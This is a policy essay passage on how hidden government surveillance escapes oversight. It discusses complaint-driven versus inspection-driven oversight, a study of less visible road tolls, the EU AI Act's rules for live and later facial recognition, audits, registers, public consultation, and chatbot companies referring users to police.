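Disclosing how a surveillance system works can deter people from lawful activity, but secrecy is an unreliable way to prevent this. Secrets leak, as the NSA's did through Edward Snowden, and people who do not know a system's limits may overestimate its reach. Many Britons, for example, thought that police used live facial recognition far more widely than they did. If an honest description of a system would frighten people out of lawful activity, that is a reason to limit the system.

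### Experts as a substitute for public opinion

If public opinion is a poor guide to harm, a government might ask experts to rank surveillance systems and then regulate the worst ones first. Experts can count things that the public cannot see, but they have no common scale of harm. Somebody would have to decide how many short stops in the street are as bad as one night in a cell, and knowing how the software works does not help to make that value judgment.

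Experts also miss things, as the UK's data protection regulator missed the bias in the national police database. And if experts' estimates decided policy, citizens would be governed by the judgments of people they could not vote out.

It seems better for auditors and researchers to find out what a system does, to whom and how often, and for elected representatives to decide whether its benefits are worth the harm. But the auditors and researchers would then also decide what to count. A table of wrongful arrests, for example, leaves out people who stayed away from a demonstration because they feared being watched, so citizens need some say in what the auditors look for.

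### Fire alarms and police patrols

Much of the trouble with hidden surveillance comes from how governments look for problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress routinely inspects agencies for misconduct. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and acts when they do. The labels are metaphors and do not refer to actual policing.

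McCubbins and Schwartz argued that "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress responds to complaints from citizens and interest groups, is more efficient than "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for problems itself. They concluded that a Congress that rarely inspects agencies has not necessarily neglected its duty. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* notes that legal and political scholars have largely adopted the distinction between the two kinds of oversight.

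Fire alarms work only if victims can tell what happened to them. As a rough model,

complaints = people wronged × share who realise why × share of those who complain

Suppose a police van and a welfare score each wrong 1,000 people, and 20% of the victims who realise what happened complain. If 90% of the van's victims realise that a camera picked them out, there will be 180 complaints. If only 5% of the score's victims realise what happened, there will be 10.

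Now suppose the welfare office made 20,000 decisions, so that 5% of them were wrong. A random sample of 400 will include about 20 wrong decisions. An auditor who recognises 80% of those will find about 16.

The audit finds 16 victims, only six more than the complaints revealed, but it also suggests that at least 4% of decisions are wrong. Ten complaints out of 20,000 decisions look like an error rate of 0.05%, so officials can dismiss them as isolated cases.

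These figures are invented, but the pattern occurs in real cases. The Dutch ombudsman's early criticism concerned only 232 families, but the government later recognised tens of thousands of victims.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, has advantages too, because victims notice things that inspectors miss. Most of the known cases of American officers stalking people with license plate data came to light because the victims complained. A person being stalked often knows the officer and can guess where the information came from, whereas an inspector sees an ordinary entry in a log.

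Inspectors' access to the software also limits what routine inspection can find. The National Physical Laboratory ran its own searches on it and so found the bias that the British regulator had missed. Such tests cost money, and legislators have little to gain by paying for them, because the people the tests protect do not know they are at risk.

### When tolls became less visible

If hidden surveillance loses politicians fewer votes, they may allow more of it. There is no good direct test of this, but economists have studied a similar question about taxes. Finkelstein's *E-ZTax* (2009) examined what happened to US road tolls when electronic payment replaced cash.

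She first checked that electronic payment made tolls less noticeable. In a survey of 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show, 85% of those who had paid electronically misstated the toll, compared with 31% of those who had paid cash. A survey of New Jersey commuters found a similar gap, 83% compared with 40%.

She then collected the toll histories of 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, covering about 50 years on average. Because they adopted electronic payment at different times, she could compare changes in tolls before and after adoption. Once about 60% of payments were electronic, which took around 14 years, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been.

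Her model of the government's decision shows how visibility matters. In a simplified form, the government sets the toll that gives it the largest value of

λ × revenue − (1 − λ) × f(E) × C(perceived toll)

Here λ is the weight the government puts on revenue, C is the political cost of the toll that voters think they pay, and f(E) is a multiplier that is larger in election years. If electronic payment weakens the link between the real toll and the perceived one, the government can raise the toll at a lower political cost. Elections should then affect tolls less, as Finkelstein found.

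By analogy, a police force could expand a hidden database search more easily than a fleet of vans. British police did greatly expand their searches of passport photographs while few people knew about them. But live cameras also spread quickly in Britain, in full view, so this comparison gives the idea little support.

The analogy has other weaknesses. Drivers who paid electronically and got the toll wrong tended to overestimate it, so underestimating tolls does not explain why they rose. Drivers may instead have been slower to notice increases. They also became less likely to change their journeys when tolls rose, which gave authorities a financial reason to charge more whatever voters thought. That reason does not usually apply to surveillance, which costs money instead of raising it. Both surveys were small, and neither was nationally representative.

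Finkelstein points out that a less visible charge can even be good for society if it raises needed government revenue while changing people's behaviour less. Evidence that low visibility leads to more of something therefore doesn't show that the extra amount is bad. Still, the study carefully demonstrates that officials respond to what voters notice as well as to what voters pay.

### The EU's line between live and later identification

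The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats visible and hidden facial recognition differently. It bans police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a banned use in which police put mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. British police, whom the Act does not bind, use their vans in a similar way.

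The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the three exceptions. Police may look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against a specific, imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also look for people suspected of certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before using these exceptions.

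The Act permits later identification, which British police call retrospective, but classes it as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. The rules in the table come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| | Live identification by police in public | Later identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Permission with conditions |
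| Approval by a judge or independent authority | Before each use, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | A request before use or within 48 hours, but none for first identifying a suspect |
| Reports to supervisors | A notice of each use | A yearly report, which may combine many uses |
| Starting date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for many older systems |

The 48-hour rule allows an administrative authority to approve later searches if a court can review its decision. Because the rule exempts searches used to first identify a suspect, a search like the one that led English police to Alvi Choudhury would probably need no outside approval in the EU. The Act forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based on the match alone, but human checks did not prevent Choudhury's arrest.

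The European Commission's *Recital 32* gives the official reasons for the stricter rule. Live identification may affect the private life of much of the population, create a "feeling of constant surveillance" and deter people from attending protests. Its errors can discriminate against some groups, and its immediate effects leave little time for checks.

Two of these reasons apply equally to later identification. A search of passport photographs can involve tens of millions of people, and the British tests found serious bias in a database search. Later identification does allow more time, although that does not guarantee a proper check.

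The feeling of being watched depends mostly on visibility, but it is also a harm if it keeps people from protesting. The line between acceptable and unacceptable surveillance therefore can't be cleanly attributed to either harm or visibility. Hidden systems can cause the same fear. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), by Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas, argues that the prospect of being identified months after a public event can deter people from attending. They add that later identification may be more intrusive than real-time identification, because police have more footage and more time to analyse it.

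The best defence of treating live and later identification differently is that live cameras scan everyone who passes, while a later search normally starts from a crime. Recital 95 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, states that later identification must be targeted and must not become indiscriminate surveillance or a way to avoid the live ban.

This seems a good reason to restrict live cameras more tightly, but not to supervise later searches more loosely. The Act requires police to notify two supervisory authorities of each live use, according to the European Commission's *Recital 36*. For later searches, supervisors may see only combined yearly figures unless they ask for the files. People rarely learn of later searches and so rarely complain about them, which is a reason to inspect these searches more.

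The dates widen the gap between the rules for live and later identification. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for later identification to December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An older police system could therefore run for five and a half years after the ban on live identification began before the high-risk rules applied to it.

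The delay occurred because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, and a ban needs fewer of both than detailed duties do. Still, European law restricted the visible form of identification years before the invisible one.

### Registers and notices

A public register of government algorithms lets people find out that a system exists. The AI Act will require public authorities to register high-risk systems in an EU database and forbid them to use any that are missing from it. But police systems go into a part of the database that only the Commission and national supervisors can read. Giannini and Tas criticise this restriction as a loss of democratic accountability.

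The main evidence for registers comes from Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. It is mixed because the city's tests and its willingness to stop the project mattered as well as its openness. Nobody has measured whether registers reduce harm in general. Few people are likely to read them, and American experiments on the Snowden leaks suggest that information about surveillance does not always change opinion. Registers are probably most useful to journalists, lawyers and auditors, who can warn everyone else.

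Under the AI Act, organisations must tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. A separate EU data protection law governs such notices by police. A notice can let victims complain about a harm that would otherwise stay hidden. Dutch parents would have been better placed to complain if they had known that software was scoring them.

However, a claimant cannot learn what went wrong from a notice that says only that an office uses AI. Robodebt's victims all received letters, and the scheme still ran for years. A notice is useful only if it gives the reason for the decision and the claimant can bring an appeal whose result binds the agency in similar cases. The Australian tribunals could correct individual debts but did not stop the department from raising new ones by the same method.

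### Audits and incident reports

Audits have the strongest evidence of any remedy considered here, because they have found serious faults that complaints had not, such as the bias in the British police database and the unreliable hot lists in Los Angeles. External audits were also popular in the American survey on plate readers.

British police chiefs reversed their own correction for the bias, so finding a fault does not guarantee that it will be fixed. An auditor therefore needs the power to publish results or suspend a system, or must report to somebody who has that power.

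Auditors also need records. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for a slow scandal like the Dutch childcare affair, where most of the evidence could have disappeared before anyone looked for it. The 2026 amendment is more helpful because it will let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, get documents about a system through the market surveillance authority (the national supervisor) when their work requires it. The text does not require a complaint first.

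Incident reporting is weaker. An organisation that identifies a serious incident must tell the system's supplier and the authorities, although police may leave out sensitive operational data. The duty applies only once the organisation recognises the incident, so a police force that wrongly believes it arrested the right person will not report the error. Compulsory reports would still improve on databases compiled from the news, which record only what journalists have found.

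### Asking the public

Deliberation addresses ignorance directly by giving a small, selected group of citizens time and evidence before asking for their recommendations. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute ran the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the British public heard from specialists and debated biometric technology. They called for new legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for it.

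A group of fifty people who have heard from speakers shows what people think once they know more. It cannot consent on behalf of a country, though, and whoever picks the speakers can influence the result. If the group's views closely match a poll of the general public, the poll result probably doesn't depend on ignorance. If the group is much more critical, the government should be wary of citing the poll. This comparison is a practical but partial way to carry out the test that Newey finds in Williams.

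Scotland's national conversation on live facial recognition was closer to a consultation. The Scottish Police Authority's *Live Facial Recognition Report* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 10 April to 4 May 2025 and received 2,694 responses. The authority, which oversees the national police force, organised it with the force and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner.

Respondents were almost evenly split on police use of the cameras, with 49% comfortable and 48% uncomfortable. About 60% were comfortable with each of three examples of how police might use them. Describing a specific use made the cameras more acceptable, as it did in England.

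The 49% should not count as an estimate of Scottish opinion. The survey was a public exercise, not a random sample, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part. Only 3% of respondents had no clear view, compared with a quarter in the Home Office's random sample. A questionnaire also does not give people time to learn and reconsider.

The best feature of Scotland's consultation on live cameras was that it took place before the police adopted them, when a negative answer could still affect the decision. In the survey, 64% wanted the police to do more public engagement. Consulting people about database searches and risk scores would be even more useful, because nobody will come across those in the street.

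### AI companies that monitor their users

Companies such as OpenAI can claim a form of consent that a police force cannot, because people choose to use a chatbot, agree to the company's terms and may leave. Williams's principle concerns coercive power, so it does not apply directly to these companies.

This consent is weak if users do not know what they have agreed to, and few seem to. Leaving a service does little good if its rivals also monitor their users. When a company refers someone to the police, its decision can lead to a visit from armed officers or an arrest. The company's power is then coercive, and the person has a claim to the justification that Williams demanded from states.

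A large majority of Canadians wanted a duty to report, which is a good reason for Parliament to consider a law. Their support does not settle whether such a law would be legitimate, because some of them may never use a chatbot, and they cannot consent for users who might be reported by mistake.

Canada's bill would require companies to publish their referral criteria and the number of referrals. Like a register, this would tell users and legislators what the rules are, but not whether staff apply them well. Checking that would require an outside auditor to read a random sample of cases. The sample should include conversations that staff dismissed as well as ones they referred, since staff decided not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account.

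Unlike an audit of a welfare office, such an audit lets another stranger read conversations that users thought were private. The auditor could remove names and check only a few hundred cases, but users would still lose some privacy.

Without audits, companies will be criticized mostly for the people they fail to report. If a company fails to report someone who then kills people, it becomes national news and the families sue. If it reports someone by mistake, the police may visit a frightened person who tells nobody, or they may never visit and the person won't find out. A company that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to report more and more people, even if most of the additional reports are mistaken.
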